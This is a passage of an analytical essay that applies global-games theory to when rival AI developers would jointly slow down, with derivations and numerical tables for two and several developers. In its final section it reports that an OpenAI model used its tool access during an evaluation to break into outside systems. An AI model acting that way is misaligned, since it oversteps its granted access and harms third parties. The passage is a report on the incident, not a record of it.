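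More precise signals make each step smaller. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the second round lowers the cutoff only from 9 to 8.78, and it takes more than thirty further rounds to come within 0.1 of 7, compared with five when the standard deviation is 1. The end point is the same, but nobody at an AI company reasons through thirty rounds of what the other side thinks. Morris and Shin offer a shortcut. A player can estimate the state from its own signal, suppose that every possible share of opponents taking each action is equally likely, and choose the best response. With one opponent, that means supposing even odds that the opponent slows. This is wrong away from the cutoff. When the standard deviation is 1, for example, a developer with a signal of 8 should give its rival a 76% chance of slowing. The shortcut still leads to the right choice, because a developer that would slow at even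 odds would also slow at better odds.

Each developer compares its own signal with the threshold, so when the true level is near the threshold, one may slow while the other races. Morris and Shin note that, for a given true state, the players' decisions are independent of each other. If the true level is exactly 7 and the signal errors have a standard deviation of 1, each developer slows with probability one-half, and half the time one slows while the other races. At a true level of 8, both slow in 71% of cases and exactly one does in 27%. At 9, both slow about 95% of the time. A developer can therefore follow the equilibrium strategy and still slow alone. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this risk is limited to a narrow range around the threshold, and both developers slow about 95% of the time once the true level reaches 7.2.

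### Joint gain against payoff gap

The calculation at even odds gives a general rule. A developer that thinks its rival equally likely to slow or race gets the average of its two slowing payoffs if it slows, and the average of its two racing payoffs if it races. Slowing is better when

(both slow) + (slow alone) > (race alone) + (both race).

Moving one term across on each side turns this into

(both slow) − (both race) > (race alone) − (slow alone).

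The left side is the joint gain and the right side is the payoff gap. Two developers with equal payoffs and small private errors therefore slow down exactly when the joint gain exceeds the payoff gap. In the base example, both sides equal 22 at θ = 7. At θ = 8 the joint gain is 26 and the payoff gap stays at 22, so the developers slow down.

van Damme and Carlsson describe risk dominance through the cost of a mistake, which gives the same answer. For each equilibrium, multiply together what each player would lose by deviating from it alone. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product. At θ = 8, a developer loses 6 points by racing when both were going to slow and 2 by slowing when both were going to race. The products are 36 and 4, so joint slowing is risk-dominant. At θ = 7, each mistake costs 4 and the products are equal.

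With the payoffs written out, the joint gain is *p*₂·*D* − *c* and the payoff gap is *g* + *c* + *m* + *k*. The threshold is the acceleration level at which they are equal:

*p*₂·*D* = 2*c* + *g* + *m* + *k*

The right side is 4 + 6 + 10 + 4 = 24 in the base example. The expected loss from catastrophe when both developers race is 4(θ − 1), and it reaches 24 at θ* = 7. If each unit of acceleration adds a risk of *a* when both race, the formula can also be written as

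θ* = 1 + (2*c* + *g* + *m* + *k*) / (*a*·*D*).

The gap between θ* and 1 is inversely proportional to *D*, so doubling *D* from 100 to 200 halves the gap and lowers θ* from 7 to 4. When *D* is 750, the threshold falls to 1.8, the level that METR's estimate for Anthropic implies. In the model, a developer at that level would slow down only if it counted the catastrophe as a loss of at least seven and a half times the developer's own value.

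Both developers would be better off slowing together from θ = 1.5, but each races until θ reaches the threshold of 7. At θ = 6, for instance, both get −20 from racing and would get −2 from slowing together. Up to θ = 5, the prisoner's dilemma prevents a joint slowdown. From 5 to 7, slowing together is an equilibrium, and only doubt about whether the other will slow prevents it. In the investment example, doubt is the only obstacle. Investing together is both worthwhile and an equilibrium from *r* = 0, but the players wait until *r* = ½.

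The developers can't reliably remove the doubt by telling each other their estimates. Morris and Shin, drawing on work by Sandeep Baliga and Stephen Morris, consider a version of the investment example in which each player gains or loses slightly when the other invests, whatever it does itself. If the effect is a loss or zero, the players can announce their signals truthfully and reach the efficient outcome. If it is a gain, each has a reason to talk the other into investing even when it plans to stay out, so truthful announcements can't support the efficient outcome. The developers are in this second position, because a racing developer gains 18 points at θ = 7 if its rival slows. Partly informative talk may still help, and repeated dealings or institutions often let players do better than they would in the one-off game. But a rival has reason to discount a company's announcement that acceleration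 is dangerously high, even when the announcement is true.

### Which costs count twice

Only *c* is multiplied by 2 in the formula, because a developer bears the cost of delay whenever it slows, whatever its rival does. It loses market position and investors only if the rival races, which at even odds happens half the time. The expected cost of slowing is therefore *c* + (*m* + *k*)/2, and a developer that races has an expected gain of *g*/2 from being the only one to race. Adding the two and doubling to remove the fractions gives 2*c* + *m* + *k* + *g*.

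In the base example, one point less of delay cost lowers the threshold by half a unit of acceleration, and one point less of lost market position or investor pressure lowers it by a quarter. What matters is therefore the size of each loss and also the circumstances in which it occurs:

| Change to the base example | Right side of the formula | θ* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 7 |
| Investors punish any slowdown, joint or not | 28 | 8 |
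| Delay costs nothing when both slow | 22 | 6.5 |
| A fine of 4 on any developer that races | 16 | 5 |
| A fine of 4 only on a developer that races alone | 20 | 6 |

The second row matters because the base example assumes that investors punish a developer only for falling behind a rival. If they also sold shares during a joint pause because the industry's revenue would arrive later, the same 4 points of pressure would count twice. The two fines differ for the same reason, since a developer that expects to race alongside its rival would escape a fine on lone racers only.

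The formula does not include *p*₁, the risk that one racer creates. Slowing reduces the danger by *p*₁·*D* if the rival slows, since nobody is then racing, and by (*p*₂ − *p*₁)·*D* if the rival races, since one racer remains. A higher *p*₁ raises the first reduction and lowers the second by the same amount, so their average is *p*₂·*D*/2 whatever *p*₁ is. The threshold therefore remains at 7 when *p*₁ is 0.82 of *p*₂, as in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, although the range with two equilibria is then much wider.

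*p*₁ cancels only if a developer thinks racing alone is equally dangerous whether it or its rival does it. At θ = 7, the distrustful developers from the previous section each estimate a 10% risk if they race alone and a 14% risk if the rival does. If both risks grow in proportion to θ − 1, the threshold rises from 7 to 8.2. Distrust of the rival's safety work therefore delays a slowdown even when the two developers agree on the danger of both racing.

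The formula also assumes strategic complements, which the base example has because *m* + *k* exceeds *g*. Otherwise the developers may be in a game of Chicken, where each wants to do the opposite of the other. Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018) extend the method to such cases in *Monotone Global Games*. In one of their examples, two countries can each be aggressive or back down. If there is slight uncertainty about the first country's taste for aggression, the second backs down whenever the first's taste is at least slightly stronger than its own. By analogy, the developer with more to gain from racing alone would race and the other would slow down.

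### Developers with different payoffs

Real developers are unlikely to have identical payoffs. Suppose one has the payoffs of the base example, and the other has impatient investors, so that it would lose 12 by slowing alone instead of 4. If each faced a rival just like itself, the first would slow above 7 and the second above 9. When they face each other, both switch at the same level, about 7.7.

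The lecture slides *Global Games* (Oyama, 2024) show why there is a single threshold. Each developer needs the rival's probability of slowing to reach some minimum before slowing is worthwhile. At θ = 7.7, that minimum is about one-third for the first developer and two-thirds for the second. Oyama proves that the probabilities the two assign to each other's slowing, each judged from its own cutoff signal, must add up to one. The developers therefore switch where their two minimum probabilities also add up to one. Their cutoffs differ slightly, and the difference shrinks to zero as the errors in their signals do.

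The second developer's impatient investors thus delay the first developer's slowdown from 7 to 7.7, and the first developer's patient investors bring the second's forward from 9 to 7.7. A company could therefore make a slowdown more likely by reducing its own losses from slowing alone, even if its rival's losses stayed the same, as long as the rival knew about the reduction.

### What happens when slowing is never dominant

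If one racer is as dangerous as two, so that *p*₁ = *p*₂, as Tan assumes, a developer never slows alone and the elimination from above has nowhere to start. The payoffs at θ = 20, where the chance of catastrophe is 76%, illustrate the problem:

| θ = 20, *p*₁ = *p*₂ | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | −2 | −92 |
| **Race** | −70 | −76 |

Each developer would gain 68 points by slowing down if its rival does. But if it expects the rival to race, it does 16 points better by racing too. "Always race" is therefore an equilibrium, because if both developers plan to race at every signal, neither has a reason to change its plan, however high its signal and whatever the size of the errors.

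The risk-dominant threshold is still 7, because *p*₁ drops out of the formula. At even odds, the gain from slowing is 2(θ + 1) − 16, which is positive above 7. There is also a second equilibrium, in which both developers slow above a cutoff. That cutoff tends to 7 as the errors shrink, but it is about 6.4 when they have a standard deviation of 1, because the benefit of a rival's slowing now depends on the acceleration level. Elimination from below still establishes racing at low signals, but above the cutoff it no longer selects between the two equilibria.

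This agrees with the theorem. For the theorem to apply to slowing at a level such as 8, a path must lead from that level through states where slowing is risk-dominant to a state where it is dominant. Slowing is risk-dominant at every level above 7 but dominant at none of them. Hoffmann and Sabarwal weaken the usual assumptions by showing that one dominance region can be enough, but it must be a region for the action being selected. When *p*₁ = *p*₂, their theorem therefore confirms racing below 7 but does not apply to slowing above it.

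The upper region can disappear even when a lone racer is somewhat less dangerous than two. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if (*p*₂ − *p*₁)·*D* exceeds *c* + *m* + *k*, and *p*₂ cannot be higher than 100%. With *D* = 100 and costs of 16, a lone racer must create less than 84% of the danger that two create. The ratio of 0.82 in the moratorium model barely meets this condition. In that model the risk must reach 88% before slowing alone is worthwhile, so if developers were all sure it could never get that high, they would have no upper region to reason from. A larger *D* relaxes the condition, and at *D* = 500 the ratio can be as high as 0.97. So a developer's view of how bad a catastrophe would be affects both where the threshold lies and whether the argument for slowing above it works at all. Whether slowing alone actually lowers the risk is an empirical question that belongs with the estimates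 of catastrophe severity.

Hoffmann and Sabarwal's version is also more hopeful, because in a two-player game only one player needs to have the dominance region. Suppose the first developer has the base payoffs and slows above 9 whatever happens, while the second believes that one racer is as dangerous as two and would never slow alone. If each knows how the other sees things, the second expects the first to slow above 9 and prefers to slow too, since at that level it needs only a 40% chance that its rival will slow. Elimination can then run downwards from 9. The probabilities they need add up to one at θ = 7, so both slow above 7. One developer that would slow alone at some level is therefore enough to remove the equilibrium in which everybody always races, provided its rival knows this.

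### The kind of uncertainty behind the result

The threshold of 7 also depends on what the developers are uncertain about, as van Damme and Carlsson illustrate with their hunters. In their main model, each hunter estimates how many hares are in the forest, so the hunters' estimates move together, and the uncertainty leads to a single equilibrium. In another version, each hunter may or may not come across a hare, independently of the others. Hunting the stag and chasing hares can then both remain equilibria at levels where everyone chases hares in the main model. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that which version to use depends on the situation.

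For developers, the independent version would describe private events, such as a funding crisis that forces one company to race. Suppose that both know the acceleration level exactly and that each has a 10% chance of such a crisis. If each expects the other to slow unless a crisis strikes, a developer without a crisis has a 90% chance that its rival will slow. At θ = 6 it needs only a 75% chance, so both can slow unless a crisis strikes, although in the global game they would race at that level. A joint slowdown is possible at any level above 5.4. So the global game fits better if the companies are mainly unsure how strong the acceleration is than if they are mainly unsure about each other's finances.

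Public information changes the threshold too. Suppose the private errors have a standard deviation of 1 and both developers have seen a public estimate of 6 with a standard deviation of 2. Under the formulas in Yildiz's more recent slides, the developers slow only when their overall estimate, which combines public and private data, is above about 7.4. A public estimate of 8 would lower the threshold to about 6.6. A developer with a high private signal knows that the public figure has probably pulled its rival's estimate down, so it expects the rival to be less ready to slow. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, and a public figure that is too low raises the threshold even for companies whose own data are good.

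If the companies' private errors have a standard deviation of 1, Yildiz's condition for a single threshold fails once the public estimate has a standard deviation below about 1.1. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 around its estimate of 2 suggests a standard deviation of perhaps 0.7. A public report that precise, issued when acceleration was close to 7, would leave a single equilibrium only if the companies' own errors had a standard deviation below about 0.4. Otherwise, over some range of estimates, there would again be two equilibria, one where both companies slow down and one where both race.

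## Finding the threshold for several developers

At least four companies develop frontier AI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which all backed a slowdown in September 2026. A developer with several rivals has to consider how many of them will slow, which requires only a small change to the even-odds calculation. The threshold can still change a great deal, because in a larger group each developer's restraint may remove only a small part of the shared danger.

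### A rule in three steps

The shortcut that Morris and Shin offer in place of rounds of elimination also works with several rivals. A developer should:

1. Estimate the acceleration level from its own data.
2. Suppose that every possible number of other developers slowing is equally likely.
3. Choose the action with the higher expected payoff.

With four rivals, the second step assigns a 20% chance to each possible number of them slowing, from none to all four. Morris and Shin call this uniform belief Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who recommended giving unknown events equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any.

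A developer whose signal falls exactly on the threshold would work out that every possible number of slowing rivals is equally likely. Suppose five developers each observe the true acceleration level plus an error, and the errors are independent and follow the same distribution. If the signals are ranked from lowest to highest, each developer is equally likely to hold any of the five places. A developer with no prior view of which levels are likely can't infer its place from its own signal, since a high signal could come from a high true level or a large error. It therefore thinks it equally likely that none, one, two, three or four rivals have higher signals. When its own signal is on the threshold, the rivals with higher signals are the ones that slow.

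Prior knowledge complicates this argument. A developer that knows acceleration is rarely above 10 would attribute a signal of 16 partly to error and expect most rivals to have lower signals. Morris and Shin prove that this effect fades as the errors shrink, so the rule still gives the right threshold when private data are precise enough.

If each of four rivals independently had even odds of slowing, all four would slow one time in sixteen, compared with one time in five under the uniform belief. Extreme outcomes are more likely under the uniform belief because the rivals' signals are correlated. If a developer at the threshold has badly underestimated the acceleration, nearly all its rivals have higher signals and slow, and if it has badly overestimated the acceleration, nearly all of them race.

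This difference is why risk dominance gives no clear answer for larger groups. Carlsson and van Damme compared several theories of equilibrium selection in stag hunts and found that they agree for two players but generally not for more. Suppose that five hunters must all take part to catch a stag worth 1 to each, while a hare is worth *x*. The uniform belief gives a 0.2 chance that all four others join, so it favours the stag only if *x* is below 0.2. Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance treats the hunters' choices as independent and puts the limit at about 0.28. A theory by Werner Güth puts it at 0.5 however many hunters there are. Only the first limit follows from small private errors, so the global-game threshold for several developers is the one given by the uniform belief.

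### The threshold for *n* equal developers

The following derivation applies Morris and Shin's rule for a finite number of players to the base example. It does not come from a published source.

A developer that slows bears a private cost and reduces a shared risk. In the base example with one rival, the private cost is 16 points if the rival races and 8 if it slows, including the 6 points the developer could have gained by racing alone. With more developers, we can assume that the cost falls in equal steps from 16 when nobody else slows to 8 when everybody else does. For five developers, the possible costs are 16, 14, 12, 10 and 8. Under the uniform belief each is equally likely, so the expected private cost is 12, as it is for any number of developers.

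The shared risk behaves differently. At θ = 16, the base example gives a 60% chance of catastrophe if everybody races. Suppose there are five developers, and the first racer creates 40 points of this risk, while the second, third, fourth and fifth add 8, 6, 4 and 2. A developer that slows removes the last 2 points if all the others race, and the first 40 if all the others slow. The expected reduction is (2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 40)/5 = 12 points. It would be 12 however the 60 points were divided among the five racers, because the five possible reductions always add up to the whole risk.

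The expected benefit of slowing is therefore the risk when all race, divided by the number of developers and multiplied by *D*. Developers slow when

*p*(all race)·*D* / *n* > average private cost.

For two developers this is the formula already derived, with both sides halved. For five, the benefit at θ = 16 is 60% of 100 divided by 5, which is 12, so θ* = 16. If each unit of acceleration adds a risk of *a* when all race, the threshold is

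θ* = 1 + *n* × (average private cost) / (*a*·*D*),

which in the base example is 1 + 3*n*. The last column of the table assumes that each racer contributes equally to the risk.

| Developers | Risk at the threshold if all race | θ* | Slowing dominant above θ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 36% | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 48% | 13 | 17 |
| 5 | 60% | 16 | 21 |
| 7 | 84% | 22 | never |
| 9 | would have to exceed 100% | none | never |

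Whatever the number of developers, a joint slowdown still becomes better for everybody than a joint race at θ = 1.5. At θ = 10, five developers get −36 each if they all race and −2 each if they all slow. Two developers would slow at that level, but five would not, because each developer bears the full loss from its own slowing while its rivals share the benefit.

A larger *D* offsets the effect of having more developers. Five developers would have the two-developer threshold of 7 if each counted the catastrophe as a loss of 250, two and a half times its own value. *D* would have to be 1,875 for the threshold to fall to 1.8, the level that METR's estimate implies for Anthropic, compared with 750 for two developers.

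These results assume that developers divide a fixed total risk, however many of them there are. If each developer instead adds its own chance of an accident, more developers mean more danger. Suppose each racer adds two percentage points of risk per unit of acceleration, as in the base example, and the risks add up. The benefit of one developer's restraint is then 2(θ − 1) points whatever the others do, and the threshold is 7 for any number of developers. However, independent accidents overlap, because once one company has caused a catastrophe, another company's accident does no further damage. Allowing for this raises the threshold to about 7.4 for two developers and 9.4 for five.

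Which assumption fits depends on where the danger comes from. The risks of accidents specific to each laboratory would add up roughly in this way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends on how far the most advanced firm has gone, so a fifth company at the frontier adds little. The threshold then rises steeply with the number of developers. If one racer is as dangerous as five, restraint helps only when all four rivals also slow, which has a probability of one-fifth at the threshold. A developer that assumed each rival had an independent one-half chance of slowing would put this probability at one-sixteenth. It would never slow, because its expected benefit would be only 6.25 even if catastrophe were otherwise certain.

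A larger group also makes a complete slowdown less likely just above the threshold. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1. When the true level is one unit above the threshold, each developer has an 84% chance of slowing down. The chance that all of them slow down is 71% with two developers and 42% with five.

### The conditions behind the rule

Morris and Shin's conditions, A1 to A5, concern the gain from choosing one action over the other. In the developers' game, this is the gain from slowing down, which depends on the acceleration level and on how many other developers slow down.

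| Condition | Meaning for developers | Five developers, each adding equal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A1, action monotonicity | Slowing never becomes less attractive when more of the others slow | Holds, since the private cost falls from 16 to 8 |
| A2, state monotonicity | Slowing never becomes less attractive as acceleration rises | Holds, since the risk rises |
| A3, strict Laplacian state monotonicity | Under the uniform belief, the two actions are equally good at exactly one level | Holds at θ = 16 |
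| A4, limit dominance | Racing is best at very low levels and slowing at very high ones, whatever the others do | Holds below 11 and above 21 |
| A5, continuity | A small change in a signal or in beliefs about the others changes the expected payoff only slightly | Holds |

A4 requires two dominance regions, which is harder to meet as the number of developers grows. With seven, a developer would slow alone only if the risk with everybody racing exceeded 112%, which is impossible. The cutoff of 22 would still be an equilibrium when signals are precise, but so would racing at every level.

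A1 can fail if the last developer still racing gains a lot. Suppose the only one of five developers still racing could take over most of the market, so that slowing when all four others slow costs 20 instead of 8. The average private cost rises to 14.4, and the threshold under the uniform belief is θ = 19. At that level, a developer gains 4.4 points by slowing when three others slow, but loses 5.6 by slowing when all four do. If everyone knew the acceleration level, one equilibrium would have four developers slowing and the fifth racing.

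Morris and Shin show that if A1 fails at the threshold itself, then for some distribution of errors no common cutoff is an equilibrium. They can relax A1 if the gain changes from negative to positive only once as more players join and the errors are well behaved. This weaker condition covers a bank-run model by Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner, but not the lone-racer example, in which the gain changes sign twice.

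Some developers may have better estimates than others. Morris and Shin report a result by David Frankel, Morris and Pauzner that, as errors shrink, players with identical payoffs still follow the action favoured by the uniform belief, even if some have much better information. This can fail when there are more than two players and their payoffs differ. In a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, the outcome depends on whose information is more precise. The same could be true of a market with one dominant laboratory and several small ones, and then the payoffs alone would not determine the threshold.

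### Why an infinite number of developers is a poor approximation

Morris and Shin mostly work with a *continuum* of players, meaning infinitely many, each too small to affect the total. This simplifies the mathematics and suits models of depositors or currency traders. In their investment example, the cutoff is ½ whether there are two players, twenty or a continuum, because the project's quality raises each investor's own return directly.

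In a continuum, no developer can change the total risk by slowing, so a shared catastrophe lowers the payoffs from slowing and racing by the same amount. The only difference left between them is the private cost of 8 to 16 points, which makes racing dominant at every acceleration level, however large *D* is. The formula for *n* developers gives the same result as *n* grows, because the risk divided by *n* shrinks towards zero.

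For four or five developers, the standard version could therefore mislead in two opposite ways. Someone who modelled the catastrophe correctly but assumed a continuum would conclude that no developer ever slows, although five developers in the base example have a threshold of 16. Someone who treated the reduction in risk as a private reward for slowing, worth 2(θ − 1) points, would get a threshold of 7 for any number of developers. The continuum is a reasonable shortcut when the gains and losses are private, such as those involving customers, investors or legal liability.

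### When enough developers must join

Sometimes slowing down benefits a company only if enough others do the same. For example, a government might turn a voluntary pause into a binding rule once most companies had joined, or large customers might start to require it. A company that slows gains *b* if the share of others that slow reaches some critical level, and loses *f* if it does not. A company that races gets 0 in either case.

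Under the uniform belief, the chance that at least a share *s* of the others will slow is 1 − *s*. Slowing is better when (1 − *s*)·*b* exceeds *s*·*f*, which means when

*s* < *b* / (*b* + *f*).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, developers slow once the critical share falls to a quarter. The share is likely to fall as acceleration rises, because governments and customers should need less persuading when the evidence is stronger. Oyama (2023) derives the same rule in *Global Games I* with payoffs of 1 − *c* for success and −*c* for failure, which give a critical share of 1 − *c*.

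The highest required share at which developers slow depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. Doubling *b* to 20 or halving *f* to 15 raises it from 25% to 40%. With five developers, only a few shares are possible. If one other participant is enough, slowing has an 80% chance of success and gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If two others are necessary, slowing loses 6 on average, and all five race.

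Morris and Shin first used this structure in 1998 to study attacks on a fixed exchange rate. Each speculator decides whether to sell the currency, and those who sell pay a transaction cost whether or not the attack succeeds. The central bank abandons the exchange rate if enough speculators sell, and the rate is harder to defend when the economy is weak. At the threshold, the chance of a successful attack times the profit from a devaluation, before costs, equals the transaction cost. This condition comes from the survey, which corrects the one in the 1998 paper. For the developers, *f* replaces the transaction cost and *b* + *f* replaces the profit. With *f* at 30 and *b* + *f* at 40, the chance of success at the threshold is 75%.

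They show that when speculators' information is very precise, a central bank's larger reserves make an attack less likely only by changing what speculators expect of one another. Similarly, a fund that promised to compensate companies for joining a failed slowdown could make a successful one easier to achieve while paying out very little. Developers with precise estimates would nearly all slow down, in which case the slowdown would succeed, or nearly all race, in which case few would be owed compensation.

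### How beliefs enlarge the effect of a payoff change

Szkup (2020), in *Multiplier effect and comparative statics in global games of regime change*, separates such a change into two parts. The *direct effect* is how far the threshold would move if players kept their old beliefs about where it lay. Players then realise that it has moved and adjust their own cutoffs, which moves it further. Szkup calls the factor by which these adjustments enlarge the direct effect the *multiplier effect* and proves that it is always greater than 1.

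Suppose that a compensation fund reduces the loss from a failed slowdown from 30 to 20. The highest critical share at which developers slow then rises from 25% to 33%. Suppose also that each developer has an estimate of the critical share with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and that the developers form a continuum, as in Szkup's model. If they all still believed that a slowdown succeeds only when the critical share is below 25%, each would accept a slightly higher estimate before racing, and the limit would rise to about 27%. The other six points come from each developer expecting the others to be more willing to slow too, which makes the total effect about four and a half times the direct one.

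The offer has this larger effect only if the companies know that the others received it too. If the fund wrote to each company privately and none knew about the others' offers, only the direct effect would follow. More precise information makes beliefs even more important, because a developer near the threshold then knows that small changes in the others' cutoffs will decide the outcome. With a standard deviation of one percentage point instead of ten, the multiplier in this example is about 33 instead of 4, although the final threshold is still 33%.

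Szkup also proves that the multiplier is the same for every parameter of a given game. We can therefore rank small changes that move the threshold by their direct effects alone, without further theory about what developers believe about each other. The multiplier is largest when a slowdown's success is in doubt. It adds little to the effect of a change in payoffs when the slowdown is almost sure to succeed or fail whatever one developer expects of the others.

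### Public information and several equilibria

As with two developers, a precise enough public estimate can bring back several equilibria, because each developer uses it both as evidence about the acceleration level and as a clue to what its rivals will do. Morris and Shin give the exact condition for their investment example. Let σ be the standard deviation of the private errors and τ that of the public estimate. There is a single equilibrium for every possible public estimate if

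(σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

The condition is scaled to the investment example, in which the two dominance regions are 1 apart. In the base example with five developers who contribute equally to the risk, the regions are 10 units of acceleration apart, so private errors of 1 unit count as 0.1. If the public estimate has a standard deviation of 2 units, the left side of the condition is about 3.5, which is below 2π (about 6.3), and there is one equilibrium. With a standard deviation of 1.5 units, the left side is about 11.7 and the condition fails. If the public estimate is then exactly 16, in one equilibrium developers slow whenever their overall estimate is above about 11.7, and in another they wait until it reaches about 20.3.

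A single equilibrium is harder to maintain with several developers than with two. If private errors are 1 unit, the public estimate must have a standard deviation above about 1.7 for five developers to have a single equilibrium, compared with 1.1 for two. Each unit of acceleration changes the gain from slowing by 0.8 points when five developers share the risk and by 2 points when two do. The others' choices change it by 8 points in both cases, so they matter more relative to acceleration when there are five developers. If the public report has a standard deviation of 0.7, roughly what METR's range suggests, there would be a single equilibrium near the threshold only if the five companies' own errors were below about 0.17.

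The critical-mass game has a similar condition, which Szkup states for general payoffs. If the public estimate of the critical share has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, private estimates must be accurate to within about 2.5 points to guarantee one equilibrium. Companies are unlikely to know that precisely how many participants would move a government to act. A slowdown that depends on a critical mass therefore seems quite likely to have several equilibria, and a public announcement could determine which one the companies reach.

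Some indirect evidence suggests that people treat public information this way. Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's work on Super Bowl advertising, which costs more per viewer than advertising to smaller audiences. Chwe found that the companies that pay this premium tend to sell goods whose value depends on other people buying them too. A viewer of a Super Bowl advertisement learns about the product and also that millions of others have just seen the same advertisement. This evidence depends on Chwe's own judgement of which goods have this kind of value.

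Several equilibria can also return when players act in many periods and learn between them. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan show this in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, using the same assumptions about information that guarantee a single equilibrium when everybody acts once. AI developers repeatedly choose whether to slow down, with new models and benchmark results every few months, so a threshold from a one-off game describes a single round of their decisions better than the whole sequence.

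### When developers do not know how good their estimates are

All these calculations assume that each developer knows how large its own error is likely to be. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, which suggests that developers may not know this. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves *ambiguity*. In *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, Ui (2024) studies players who face ambiguity and judge each action by the worst case they consider possible.

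In one of Ui's examples, many people decide whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails, and staying out pays 0. The project succeeds only if it is good and more than two-thirds of the people invest. With no further information, there are two equilibria: everybody invests, or nobody does.

Now each person receives a private signal that the project is good or bad. The signal is right with a probability between one-half and 1, but nobody knows the exact probability. For someone with a bad signal, the worst case is that signals are always right and the project is certain to fail. For someone with a good signal, the worst case is that signals are right only half the time, because then half of the others have bad signals and stay out, and the project fails because too few people invest. Both groups therefore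 stay out, and the only equilibrium is that nobody invests.

Ui proves more generally that ambiguity about the quality of signals makes players more inclined to choose an action with a constant payoff. If that action is also the better one under the uniform belief before any signals arrive, enough ambiguity leaves a single equilibrium where signals of known poor quality would allow several. In the critical-mass game, racing has a constant payoff of 0, so ambiguity makes developers more reluctant to slow down.

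The result does not apply to the base example, where the payoff from racing is not constant. Ui's theorem also requires that this payoff never rise when others slow, but at θ = 7 it rises from −24 to −6 when the only rival slows. With two developers, the worst case for either action is that the rival races and acceleration is at the top of the plausible range. Slowing then adds 16 points of private losses but removes 2(θ − 1) points of expected catastrophe. A developer that judged each action by this worst case would slow if it could not rule out acceleration above 9, even if its best estimate was 6. Ambiguity can therefore favor either racing or slowing, depending on whether the developer counts the catastrophe among the risks of racing.

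## Estimating lost market position

The base example assumed that a developer slowing down alone loses 10% of its value in market position (*m*) and that one racing alone gains 6% (*g*). These two figures account for 16 of the 24 points that set the threshold. A developer can replace them with its own estimates, starting from the length of the delay, and compare the results with some evidence from companies that held back work in 2026.

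### From a delay to *m* and *g*

The calculation needs four inputs:

1. The months of lead lost, meaning how far the developer falls behind relative to its rival. This is often less than the announced length of a pause, because staff and computers can do other useful work in the meantime and the rival may have delays too.
2. The value of a month at the front, meaning the percentage of its business that the developer loses for each month of lead lost.
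3. The lasting share, meaning the proportion of that business that never comes back.
4. The rival's share, meaning how much of the loss goes to the rival and not to third parties or to nobody.

The first three multiplied together give *m*, and *m* times the fourth gives *g*.

Suppose a developer falls four months behind and loses 5% of its business for each month of delay, or 20% in total. Half of those customers never return, so the lasting loss is 10%, which is *m* in the base example. If a rival of the same size picks up 60% of that lasting loss, it gains 6%, which is *g*. If the rival were twice as large, the same customers would add only 3% to its value, and the two developers would no longer have identical payoffs.

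Customers who leave and come back cost far less. Investors usually value a fast-growing company at many times its yearly revenue. If the multiple is 20, losing a tenth of revenue for six months costs 0.25% of the company's value, while losing the same tenth for good costs 10%. The lasting share therefore has a very large effect on the result. The next table keeps the four-month delay and the other inputs fixed, assumes that returning customers stay away for six months, and uses the formula for θ* with the other payoffs of the base example:

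| Departing customers who never return | *m* | *g* | θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| A quarter | 5.4 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Half | 10.3 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 11 |

A shorter slowdown costs a developer less, but it probably removes less risk too, so developers won't necessarily start one at a lower level of acceleration. If halving the length halved both the risk removed and every cost, the threshold would stay at 7. Length matters when the costs don't grow in proportion to the risk removed. For example, customers may hardly notice a delay of a few weeks but sign a long contract with a competitor after half a year. The early weeks of the slowdown would then remove more risk relative to the business lost than the later ones.

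### How *m* and *g* move the threshold

Changes in *m* and *g* move the threshold and the boundaries on either side of it:

| Change to the base example | *m* | *g* | Racing dominant below | θ* | Slowing dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| The slower loses twice as much | 20 | 6 | 5 | 9.5 | 14 |
| The rival gains everything the slower loses | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
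| Both double | 20 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

With *m* at 20, a joint slowdown is still an equilibrium from θ = 5, but no developer would start one by itself until θ reaches 14, when the chance of catastrophe is 52% if both race. A larger *g* instead keeps the game a prisoner's dilemma up to a higher θ.

The second row, where *m* doubles and *g* stays at 6, also assumes that all of the extra loss goes to somebody other than the rival. If the rival kept its 60% share of the loss, *g* would rise to 12, and the threshold would be 11 instead of 9.5. Estimating *m* therefore requires estimating where the customers go.

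That question is harder with several developers. Suppose there are five, and each one that slows loses 2.5 points to every rival that races, with the rival gaining 60% of those points. A developer that slows alone then loses 10 points, and one that races alone gains 6. These values reproduce the equal steps behind the five-developer threshold of 16. If customers instead all move to whoever has the best model, each developer that slows loses the full 10 points even if only one rival is still racing. That last racer would then gain 24 points, more than in the earlier five-developer example where the game stopped being one of strategic complements.

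The tables also keep *m* fixed as acceleration rises, which is probably wrong, because the same pause leaves a developer's products further behind its rival's when AI progress is faster. If *m* grows in proportion to θ and equals 10 at θ = 7, the threshold stays at 7, but slowing becomes dominant only above 14 instead of 9. If each unit of acceleration added four points or more to *m*, the commercial loss would grow at least as fast as the expected loss from catastrophe, and there would be no threshold.

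### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI slowed part of its work twice in the late summer of 2026. The first pause followed a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Forkast reports that an OpenAI model had used its access to software tools to break into outside systems during an evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding desired results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

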